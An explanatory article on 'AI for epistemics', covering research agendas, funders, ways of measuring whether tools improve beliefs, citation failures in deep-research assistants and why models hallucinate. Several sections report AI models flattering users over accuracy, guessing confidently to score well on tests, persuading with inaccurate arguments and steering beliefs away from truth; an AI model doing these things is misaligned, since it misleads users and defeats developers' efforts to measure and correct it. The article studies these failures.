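# AI for epistemics: using AI to improve how societies form, test and share beliefs

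## What AI for epistemics is and where the idea came from

AI for epistemics is the effort to build and use artificial intelligence to help people and institutions hold more accurate and better-reasoned beliefs. "Epistemics" comes from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. It means how people and institutions form, test and share beliefs, and how well those practices lead them to the truth. Examples of such practices include a newsroom's rules about sources and a jury's habits of argument.

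Forethought is a research organisation that studies how societies might handle the arrival of very capable AI. Its essay *AI for AI for Epistemics* uses the term "AI for epistemics" for both getting AI systems to give answers that lead people towards the truth and building tools that improve their users' epistemics. *Hackathon categories*, an undated brief for programmers who wanted to try building such tools, includes work at the level of individual users, society as a whole, and AI systems themselves. Work inside AI systems counts only if outsiders can see what is going on there.

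AI can help people form, test and share beliefs in everyday situations. Someone who wonders whether to eat eggs every morning can form a belief by asking an AI system to gather the nutrition research and show where the studies disagree. A parent who has drafted a letter arguing for a later school start can test that belief before acting on it by having an AI system look for the weakest step in the argument. AI can also help with sharing beliefs. When a misleading post spreads on the social network X, an AI system can draft a short note with the missing context, which appears under the post if readers of differing politics rate it helpful.

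In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Beisbart (2026) asks whether people are justified in basing beliefs on AI outputs at all, given how little anyone understands about how many of these systems work. AI for epistemics is the practical counterpart to this question. Its practitioners assume that people will consult AI, and try to make that go well. They also know that AI can make beliefs worse, and much of their work is meant to prevent that.

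### Language models, assistants and harnesses

Nearly all of these tools run on a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model stores a vast amount of information about the world in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers then fine-tune it with examples and with rewards for good output. Users can then retrieve the stored information by asking questions. Because the training data end at a certain date, a model with no other source has no information about last week's news.

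An assistant, the product most people encounter, is a general-purpose AI system that they question in ordinary language, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. It consists of one or more language models, standing instructions, a chat window and usually web search.

A harness, also called a scaffold, is the program around a language model that makes it search, split up a task, repeat steps and combine the results. The hackathon brief has a simple one, "Honest Friend", for people who want frank comments on their writing. Assistants tend to go easy on their users, and harsh criticism is unpleasant to read, so the design separates the two problems:

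1. The user submits a draft.
2. The harness wraps the draft in a prompt written to bring out severe criticism.
3. It passes that criticism to a second prompt, which sets the model up as a sympathetic but plain-spoken friend whose task is to make sure the writer has understood the objections.
4. The "friend" writes back.

A more elaborate version adds rounds between the second and third steps, in which models argue over whether each objection holds and drop the ones that don't. Only the order of the calls and the wording of the prompts are new. The language model can stay the same, so a small team that can't afford to train one can still build something in this field. Forethought judges that the quality of the models was the main obstacle about two years before the essay, and that the bigger obstacle now is that nobody has built many of the tools that current models could support.

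### Finding things out, and being trusted to the right degree

The most common way of dividing the field comes from researcher Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024). It separates work that improves AI's own ability to find things out from work that helps AI's findings spread and be trusted to the right degree.

Work on ability aims to raise AI's epistemic abilities relative to its other abilities, so a general improvement in AI would not count. Finnveden offers three comparisons to make this precise.

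One comparison is between how well AI can persuade people of true things and how well it can persuade them of anything. Another is between understanding the world (forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy, philosophy) and building new technology (coding, robotics, laboratory biology). Finnveden argues that methods that speed up understanding may do little to speed up technology, because the two kinds of work differ. People who build technology usually get quick feedback from experiments, can often write down exact mathematical models, and can work on one part at a time. People who try to understand a political crisis have to combine messy evidence from several disciplines and correct for their own partisanship. Finnveden grants that each of these differences has exceptions.

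The remaining comparison is between the knowledge developers can get an AI system to use for their goals and the knowledge the system could use for goals of its own. A gap between the two would be dangerous if the system's goals were bad. It would be a nuisance even if they were harmless, because developers can train a system only on what they can measure, and it is easier to measure whether someone has been persuaded than whether they have been persuaded of something true.

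This scheme puts measurement under ability, on the reasoning that a good test gives developers something to improve against for years. The essay's example projects include experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth on questions that are hard to verify, and using AI to write and resolve forecasting questions in bulk.

The other half of the map is about trust in AI. People may ignore a sound AI analysis because it came from a machine, or accept a poor one because it is well written. Projects to address this include an independent body that evaluates the truthfulness of popular AI systems, and campaigns for good laws on AI communication and against bad ones. Finnveden devotes much less of the essay to this half, but attributes that to how the essay came to be written, not to the topic's importance.

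The two halves overlap. A published truthfulness score gives developers a target and also helps the public decide which system to rely on. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), an earlier list by Finnveden, acknowledges the same overlap between its own categories, since developing the right technology is a large part of getting it trusted.

### Producer and communicator

The 2024 essay also distinguishes two roles an AI system can play. It can be a producer of knowledge, doing original research that nobody has published before, or a communicator, talking with people and answering their questions mostly by passing on what others have found. One system can do both in a single reply, for instance by working out a new estimate of a flood risk and then explaining it to a homeowner.

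The different roles call for different safeguards. For AI as a producer, Forethought lists openness about how a result was produced, minimal censorship of results, and checks by technically competent institutions with different political ties, so that most people trust at least one of them. It also suggests a non-partisan government agency that would use AI to inform official decisions, or would review how other agencies use it.

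The worries about AI as communicator are closer to those about a broadcaster or a salesman. Companies should publish the rules by which their systems decide what to communicate. Outside evaluators should report how many of a system's statements are clearly false, whether it contradicts itself before different audiences, and whether it gives evasive answers on topics where its maker has money at stake. They could also test whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after talking with the system about it. The proposed laws include a ban on paying someone else to make their AI more favourable to you. Finnveden also warns that whoever decides what is false could abuse laws against false AI statements.

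Marchal and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, define an epistemic AI agent as an entity that can pursue epistemic goals without sustained human input and that actively shapes the epistemic environment around it. They use "epistemic goals" to mean objectives related to knowledge, understanding and truth, such as acquiring information or avoiding error. A search program that runs all night but shows nobody its results doesn't qualify, because it meets only the first condition.

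The definition does not address whether an AI system has beliefs. Philosophers disagree about that, and some hold that AI has neither justified beliefs nor an intention to communicate in the human sense. Marchal and colleagues set the dispute aside because they think a system's effect on people and other systems is what matters for ethics and safety. They list roles that such agents might fill, including scientist, historian, forecaster, educator and companion. The least obvious role is archivist, an agent that would influence what later generations can find by continually reorganising records, without asserting anything. Most of this is prediction, and the paper presents it that way.

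### Five sketches of possible tools

All this is fairly abstract. The best-known attempt to picture actual products is Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), from December of that year, which describes five:

- Community notes for everything would put short pieces of context beside misleading content anywhere on the internet, where a large consensus of readers would find them helpful.
- Rhetoric highlighting would flag sentences that persuade while misleading, or that misrepresent the work they cite.
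- Reliability tracking would show how the past claims, predictions and promises of a public figure or organisation have held up.
- Epistemic virtue evals would test AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation, and publish the scores ("eval" is the trade's word for a standard test of an AI system).
- Provenance tracing would let a reader follow any claim back through its citations to the original data or judgement.

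Forethought expects most of the tools' effect to fall on speakers, because people who know that others will notice a lie have less reason to tell one. The tools' names make them sound like aids for readers. Forethought claims only that the tools together "could at least conceivably" help bring about a public life in which honesty is rewarded.

### Where the idea came from

The idea drew on several strands of earlier work, much of it about defence. In 2020 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues wrote a report for the Alan Turing Institute in London on what they called epistemic security, the protection of the processes by which a society produces, spreads and judges reliable information. In 2021 *Truthful AI*, by Owain Evans, Finnveden and others, proposed that AI systems should meet a standard of truthfulness and discussed which institutions could hold them to it. Finnveden's list of earlier work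 in Forethought's 2024 essay also includes pieces by Beth Barnes and Daniel Kokotajlo on AI as a means of persuasion.

The January 2024 project list put more weight on what AI could add. Finnveden credits many of its ideas to Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about the consequences of advanced AI. The list gives three grounds for hope. First, people might become far more confident in an AI system's honesty than they usually can be in another person's, though in some cases only after progress in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). Second, cheap, competent AI labour would allow thorough investigations of questions that nobody now has the time to settle. Third, researchers can train an AI system only on data up to a given date, then test how often it correctly predicts what happened next. They could hardly run this experiment on a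 human expert, who would already know about later events. The work may also be urgent, according to Forethought's list, because hard decisions about AI itself are coming soon.

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which helps start new organisations, recruited people to work on the idea. It prefers the phrase "AI for human reasoning", which is somewhat wider because it includes tools that help groups coordinate and negotiate. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 each for twelve weeks of work on pilot projects in the summer of 2025. That December, Goldhaber and Sourbut of FLF, writing in a personal capacity, published an essay about shared infrastructure for reasoning. *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* starts from the observation that knowledge supports decisions at every scale, from a person's health to a whole society's affairs.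 They also posted a version as *A Full Epistemic Stack*, a name that is still used. In software, a "stack" is a set of layers that each rest on the one below. Here the layers take in messy sources, record how claims and evidence relate to each other, and assess what to believe in light of them.

FLF then funded work on the stack through a 2026 competition, announced in FLF's *Lab leaks, black holes and eggs*, with about $200,000 in prizes for AI-assisted methods of investigation. Entrants had to demonstrate their methods on difficult questions: where COVID-19 came from, whether the Large Hadron Collider (the particle accelerator near Geneva) could make a black hole that destroys the Earth, and whether eggs are good to eat. The first is bitterly disputed and the second is practically settled. The organisers chose the question about eggs as typical of many everyday questions, where deciding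 exactly what to ask can be half the challenge. By October they had announced more than $200,000 in awards. Lewis (2026), in *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest*, describes one winner, a website called HowTruthful. It shows a single statement with a five-point truth rating and the arguments on each side, and each argument opens onto its own page.

Sourbut's index of posts lists further Forethought design sketches from February 2026, on "angels-on-the-shoulder" and on tools for strategic awareness. The group of people writing about the field is small, and Forethought's acknowledgements for the December sketches include Finnveden, Evans and Goldhaber, so it is unsurprising that these documents agree about what the field is.

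### Who pays for the tools and who builds them

Philanthropy pays for much of the work aimed specifically at better reasoning, but the funding is modest and not very steady. The largest sum on offer was in the *Request for Proposals* from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which planned $8–10 million in grants, typically $100,000 to $1 million per project, for AI that forecasts events and AI that supports sound reasoning. The call closed in early February 2026. Later that month, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the fund behind the call and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund has been inactive since 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes key forecasting grants through other programmes.

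A second funding programme began in May 2025, when the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech organisation, launched $1 million in grants for open-source "truth-seeking" AI with the Cosmos Institute, a non-profit that funds AI prototypes (FIRE, 2025). FIRE presents the grants as a defence of free thought against censorship and control, whereas FLF writes about averting catastrophe. Private donors support the institute, and the company Prime Intellect provides computing power, according to Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants are back*. Despite the different motives, the resulting tools are much like those FLF funds. Cosmos Institute's *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees* includes a browser extension that shows sources and competing evidence (OpenEvidence), a program that maps whether a claim is corroborated, contested or dependent on one source (Sextant),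 and a conversational AI that makes the best case for opposing views and checks itself for bias (Interlocutor).

Most of these builders are individuals or very small teams. Forecasting has more established ones: the company FutureSearch, the small non-profit Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, and the platform Metaculus, which runs contests for bots. Nearly all of the builders use models made by the large AI companies. Coefficient Giving expected those companies to fix gross errors in their products on their own, since customers notice them, and wanted its grants to go to the subtler errors and biases that don't hurt sales.

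## How to tell whether a tool improves beliefs

Sales figures don't reflect errors that customers never notice, so builders and funders need another way to tell whether a tool is working. Most testers start with accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. To measure it, they need ground truth, an independent record of the right answers, which they sometimes have to create. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a trial of medical advice, three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on what the patient should do. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain each case.

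The trial also shows why it matters whether a tester measures the accuracy of the tool or of the people using it. Given the full scenarios, three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all since surpassed by newer models) named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Members of the public who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They did worse than a control group who used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

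In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, users often failed to pick it out from the wrong ones. The models' exam scores were a poor guide to how well users did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on matching exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than real users and predicted real users' results poorly. A tester who wants to measure users' beliefs therefore has to score their final answers.

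### Calibration and the Brier score

Accuracy doesn't measure how sure people are. Someone who is right 60% of the time but feels certain won't double-check before acting, as they would if they knew how often they were wrong. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match how often events happen. Events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time.

AI help can change accuracy and calibration by different amounts. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI raised people's scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their own performance by about 4. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices were badly overconfident with or without AI, but less so with it. Those who said they were 100% confident averaged about 45% accuracy with AI and 35% without it.

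Models are also overconfident, especially in answers that appear to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports how confident models were in each of four answers. Only one answer could be right, so the four figures should add up to 100%. Their total averaged roughly 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared to come from the model, and 135% to 243% when they appeared to come from the user.

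The Brier score puts accuracy and calibration into one number. For each forecast, the tester takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), squares it, and averages the results. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster makes ten forecasts and eight of the events happen:

| Forecast each time | Penalty for each of the 8 events that happened | Penalty for each of the 2 that did not | Brier score |
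|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | (0.32 + 1.28) / 10 = 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | (0 + 2) / 10 = 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | (2 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.25 |

The forecaster who always says 1.0 is right eight times out of ten, but gets a large penalty for each of the two misses. More generally, if events of some type happen with frequency *p* and the forecaster always says *q*, the average score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. Stating a probability higher or lower than one believes makes the expected score worse, so the score rewards people for stating what they really think.

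Good calibration alone doesn't show much insight. The forecaster who said 0.8 every time was perfectly calibrated but didn't distinguish the eight events that happened from the two that didn't. Someone who gave 0.95 to those eight and 0.2 to the other two would have scored 0.01. The second term in the formula also depends on the questions, because near-certain events are easy to score well on. Forecasting leaderboards have to allow for that.

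### Discernment

For tools that deal with claims people either believe or don't, the usual measure is discernment, which is belief in true claims minus belief in false ones. If a tool cuts belief in false claims from 50% to 35% but also cuts belief in true claims from 70% to 55%, discernment stays at 20 points, because the tool has only made people more sceptical. A tester who showed people only false claims would report a 15-point success.

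*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, most of the interventions lowered belief in both false and true claims. In Hong Kong, the effects were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

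A tool can make a reader's beliefs worse overall even if the gap doesn't change. If 95 of every 100 claims a reader meets are true, the imaginary tool above would make them stop believing about 14 true claims and less than one false claim. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles covering 194,438 participants and found that people were already somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. They conclude that there is more room to improve discernment by raising belief in true news than by lowering belief in false news. However, some of the scepticism seen in experiments may come from their design, including the mix of true and false items, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association.

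The size of the gap also depends on how readily people use the ends of the rating scale. An alternative measure, the AUC (area under the curve), depends only on the order of the ratings. It is the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. The two measures can disagree, so researchers who choose between them after seeing the data can pick the one that looks better. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught people the persuasion tactics often found in false claims, and reminded them that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false. In their experiment with 749 American adults, the gap grew by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale compared with no briefing, which could easily have been chance. The AUC rose from 76% to 80%, which just passed the usual threshold for statistical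 significance. Because they had registered the gap as their main measure in advance, they reported that the average improvement was not significant.

### Knowledge tests and approval across opposed groups

Discernment experiments usually test claims that the researchers have picked. To find out whether people learned about a subject, a tester can give them the same test before and after they use the tool. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 people in the UK rated true and false statements on four political topics, researched two of the topics, and then rated the statements again. The other two topics showed how much answers change when people just take a test twice. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) scores the change in knowledge separately from the change in confidence, so that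 a tester can see whether people have only become more confident.

A before-and-after test can't show whether people will do better on the next question. It also needs an answer key, and on divisive topics people may not accept the one the tester chose. In that case, the tester can ask whether people who usually disagree with each other find the same output fair or helpful. Community Notes on X uses a version of this test.

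Approval from both sides is good evidence that a tool doesn't favour one of them, but weaker evidence that what it says is true. Both sides can share a mistake, and one side may reject a true statement that embarrasses it. Pfänder and Altay found that people could tell true news from false about equally well whether or not it fitted their politics, but were considerably more sceptical of news that went against their politics, even when it was true.

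### What a sound trial looks like

A good measure still needs a fair comparison. People who choose to install a fact-checking tool are probably more careful than average, so the tester should decide at random who gets it. The comparison group should have access to ordinary web search, because that is what most people would otherwise use. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google Search or no help. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help, but overall their results were not substantively different from Google users' results. If the study had compared ChatGPT only with no help, the chatbot would have looked like a large improvement on current practice.

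Luettgau and colleagues also found nearly identical gains from chatbots and search, though the chatbot users finished 6–10% faster. The sessions were short and the models were from 2024. They point out that most search engines now show AI-written summaries, so a tester has to decide whether "ordinary search" includes them.

The tasks should resemble the ones people bring to the tool, and users should have to describe the problem in their own words. Many users in the medical trial went wrong at that step, whereas an exam question would have described the problem for them.

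Testers should also measure a tool's effects again later. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed their American participants again after a week, both the good and bad effects had disappeared. A delayed test can also show whether people have come to depend on the tool. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real. They did 21% better on average with the AI's help, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%. The study is small, so the decline needs to be replicated in a larger trial, but a single session could not have detected it.

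A randomised trial can measure the effect of assigning people to a chatbot but not, without further assumptions, the effect of what the chatbot says, because that depends partly on the user. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll who are both assigned to an uncivil chatbot and will have very different conversations with it. If researchers then compare the people whose chats turned nasty with the rest, they are partly comparing different kinds of people.

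### Why satisfied users prove little

Users' own reports of whether a tool helped can be misleading, because people can come away from a conversation far more confident but no more accurate. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked students 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five with an AI adviser. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for. On the last of the five, it always argued against the student's own answer, and it was right about half the time. In the first experiment, average confidence on that question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

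The design partly explains the flat accuracy, since students who switched every time would still have been right about half the time. But students who could tell good arguments from bad ones would have improved, and nothing in the results justified the extra confidence. In a second experiment, students never learned whether their answers were correct. An adviser that had been wrong on all four earlier questions persuaded 89% of students on the last one, and one that had always been right persuaded 90%. When students saw the correct answer after each question, as in the first experiment, the figures were 61% and 95%. This suggests that users who can't check the answers are poor at judging how reliable an adviser is. The rates are weak evidence of how often people are misled in practice, because an ordinary assistant isn't instructed to defend wrong answers.

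Ratings can also favour the less accurate system. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared a model's default version with one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. When a simulated user pushed back with wrong answers, the second version stayed accurate 81.9% of the time and the default 59.6%. Yet the more accurate version got lower ratings for satisfaction and respectfulness from the people who talked with it than the default did. Noticing the errors may not prevent this. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 599 people, found that users preferred a false answer to a refusal, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

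### Questions without an answer key

The students' questions all had known answers, but many of the questions people most want help with do not, or not yet. This is the ground-truth problem. A forecast about next month's election can be checked within weeks. A forecast about the effects of a climate policy in 2070 has a clear answer, but nobody can check it for decades. Some questions never resolve, such as whether a philosophical argument succeeds or whether a new definition makes a concept clearer. Everyday advice often falls in between. Jones and colleagues note that the results of dietary or career advice come late and depend on many other things, so a bad outcome may not reveal that the advice was bad.

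Forethought expects the difficulty of telling whether a tool improves beliefs to matter most when developers try to make the tool excellent. Up to a point, they can rely on the underlying model's generally sensible judgement. Beyond that, they need some way to tell what counts as better. Coding assistants improved so much partly because a program's failures are easy to see.

Developers can pay people to judge the outputs, but this becomes relatively more expensive as AI does more of the other development work. They can also judge the process that produced the outputs. Marchal and colleagues propose that where AI comes to know more than people do, evaluators should check whether its reasoning is plausible, testable and internally consistent. This would catch some bad work, although a consistent argument can start from a false premise. Another approach is debate, in which AI systems argue for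 opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. If developers use one AI system to judge another, they also need a reason to expect the first judge's small errors to shrink rather than grow over successive rounds of training.

### Goodhart's law and epistemic misalignment

Where truth is hard to score, developers are likely to train a tool on something that usually goes along with it. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. For example, developers might train a tool for explaining philosophical concepts on users' ratings of how much each explanation clarified. At first this works, because muddled explanations get low ratings. Once the explanations are clear, the easiest way to raise ratings further may be to use a neat analogy that leaves out the awkward case. The ratings then keep rising while the explanations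 get worse, and the developers can't tell because they have no other measure.

Research on political persuasion gives some evidence that a tool can do better on its target while becoming less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured how far UK adults' agreement shifted when they talked with models instructed to move them towards a set position. Arguments packed with information were the most convincing, but the most persuasive arguments also tended to be the least accurate, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025). A developer who treated changed minds as a sign of good explanation would have been rewarding inaccuracy.

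Forethought uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for the danger that a tool steers beliefs towards something other than the truth without anyone noticing. This can happen even if the tool has no hidden goal. Forethought worries least about short-range forecasting, where outcomes soon expose a bad method, and most about conceptual research, where people are poor judges of whether an idea is illuminating or merely satisfying. In its most extreme example, a civilisation relies on such tools to decide which digital minds are conscious. If they mislead it, the civilisation might hand the future to machines that feel nothing, or mistreat machines that do feel. Forethought says it has no clear picture of the solution, but suggests studying how current tools fail and working out what it would mean for a tool to be well calibrated on questions without a clear ground truth.

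## Researching a question: finding, weighing and tracing evidence

A claim that comes with a source is easier to check than a philosophical argument, because anyone can open the source and see whether it supports the claim. Research is therefore one of the better areas for testing how far AI answers deserve trust. The large AI companies offer assistants with ordinary web search and also a "deep research" mode, in which an AI system runs many searches and writes a long report with citations.

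### What the tool does, and where errors get in

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined the components of three leading open-source deep-research systems and found much the same design in each. A search engine finds pages, a "searcher" condenses them, a "researcher" turns the results into notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. The last three are language models with different instructions, and an error can enter whenever text passes from one component to the next.

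An AI tool asked whether magnesium tablets help people sleep first has to split the question into parts, such as which people, at what dose, and whether "help" means falling asleep sooner or sleeping longer. A common failure at this stage is to build on a mistake in the question. Laughlin's article for the consumer organisation Which?, *Can you trust AI?*, describes asking ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance (the amount that UK savers can put into tax-free accounts). The real limit was £20,000, but ChatGPT gave advice without correcting the figure. The warning sign is a fact in the answer whose only source is the user's question.

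An AI assistant's search can return old or unsuitable pages. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters found several cases when they graded assistants' answers for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Copilot reported that a bird-flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Gemini answered a serious question about Elon Musk with material from a satirical radio programme. Readers can catch such errors by checking the date and type of each cited page. Missing sources are harder to notice, but if every source on magnesium is a shop that sells it, the search has probably missed the clinical trials.

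Models are fairly good at extracting claims from one document at a time. Hirsch and colleagues checked samples from the three systems and found mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of those from components that handled single documents. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of samples. Altered quotations are a useful clue to bad extraction. When the BBC asked Perplexity about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, the answer included two quotations that appeared in none of the cited articles and a third that Perplexity had reworded. Readers can check a quotation or number in a few seconds by searching the cited page for it.

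Sources often conflict, and the tool may blend them when it has to weigh them against each other. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed assistants combining articles from different dates as if they described the same moment. In one answer, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death. Contradictions like this are a sign of blending, and so is an answer that mentions no disagreement on a subject where experts are known to disagree.

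When writing reports, models sometimes add precision that the evidence lacks. The orchestrator in TrajectoryKit, a system that runs on a small model throughout, repeatedly cited sources for statistics it had invented. An exact percentage is worth checking if its only source is a general overview. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited another component's internal notes. A more common problem is a link to a real page on the right subject that doesn't support the sentence, which a reader can discover only by reading the page.

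Hirsch and colleagues also traced faulty sentences in the finished reports to the component that introduced the fault. In AI-Q, the orchestrator was responsible for 84.7% of them, although the researcher component made mistakes more than twice as often. Many of the researcher's mistakes never reached the report. About 31% of the final errors were claims that the component's own inputs didn't support, and the rest were citation errors, such as leaving out a necessary source.

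They then separately tried giving the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes, and telling it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of claims supported by their citations from about 65% to 70%. The standard errors were three to four points, so the gain needs confirming. An AI judge scored the claims, and it agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

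### Whether the citations hold up

A citation can fail because the page doesn't exist, is about something else, or doesn't support the claim. These tools score much better on tests of the first two problems than on tests of the third.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked web addresses cited by ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. These pages probably never existed, though the archive is incomplete and a few may have been real. Google's deep-research agent had the highest rate, 13.3%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's. When three models could use a link-checking program and revise their answers, confirmed dead links fell below 1%, though the program could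 not classify another 10–20% of links.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested all three kinds of failure in 14 models on 130 research questions. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages. The pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them. More searching made this worse, as a further test of two models showed:

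| Maximum number of tool calls (such as searches) | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. Some details of the test may exaggerate the problem. If a citation came at the end of a passage, their program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not meant to cover. The AI judge also marked uncertain cases as failures.

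*OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports that, on biomedical questions, nearly all the cited papers existed, but 15.9% of them did not support the claim and another 28.1% supported it only partly. Counting both groups as failures gives an error rate of about 44%, well within the range that Onweller and colleagues found. The rate looks much lower if only the unsupported claims are counted.

An unsupported claim may still be true, and human authors miscite papers too. Onweller and colleagues did not give their questions to human researchers, so we can't tell from their figures whether a careful person would do better. But the figures do show that a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence for the sentence it follows. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, so few readers are likely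 to find the errors themselves.

### Errors in answers about the news

In May and June 2025, for a study by the EBU and BBC, broadcasters working in 18 countries and 14 languages asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions about the news. Journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, most often with sourcing (31%) or accuracy (20%).

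Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, against 30–37% for the other assistants. The rate also varied by subject. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. In the BBC's own part of the study, the overall rate had fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months. The graders worked for organisations with a stake in how assistants handle their journalism, and the prompts included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most users would not include.

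A Polish repeat of the study, presented in January 2026, had similar results (Markowska, 2026, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*). In May, the company Forum AI published a test of four chatbots on more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden errors. It graded the answers with its own AI model, so its figures depend on that model's accuracy.

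Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is more favourable to chatbots. The British fact-checking charity put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. Most errors involved omitted or outdated information, such as giving old figures as current or describing rules from one part of the UK as if they applied across the UK. Much of the gap between these studies probably comes from differences in the questions they used and what they counted as an error.

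Chatbots can still leave people better informed, as Luettgau and colleagues found with political topics. According to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, this held even when the researchers had told the chatbots to be more persuasive. But chatbots' errors now reach more people. The share of people who use chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 (EBU press release, 2025) to 10% in 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

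### Why models state falsehoods with confidence

Two NASA astronauts had just spent nine months in space on a mission planned for eight days when a Finnish journalist asked Gemini why astronauts had been stuck there. Gemini replied that they had not been stuck, and suggested that the journalist might be thinking of a science-fiction film.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace such errors to two stages of development. The first is pre-training. Some facts, such as the year a village library opened, follow no pattern. If the model has seen too little about the library to tell the right year from a wrong one, it will sometimes produce a wrong one.

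The second stage is testing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. Developers train models to do well on these tests, so they end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues want the most influential tests to stop penalising uncertainty. They argue that adding specialised tests for false answers won't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

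Training on human feedback can make the guesses sound more confident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones, and that the programs trained to imitate their ratings pick up the same preference. The wording of a question matters too. In *PhantomBench* (2026), models treated nonexistent terms as real 16% of the time when asked whether the terms existed, and 33% of the time when asked what they meant. A user who isn't sure that a law or study is real should first ask whether it exists.

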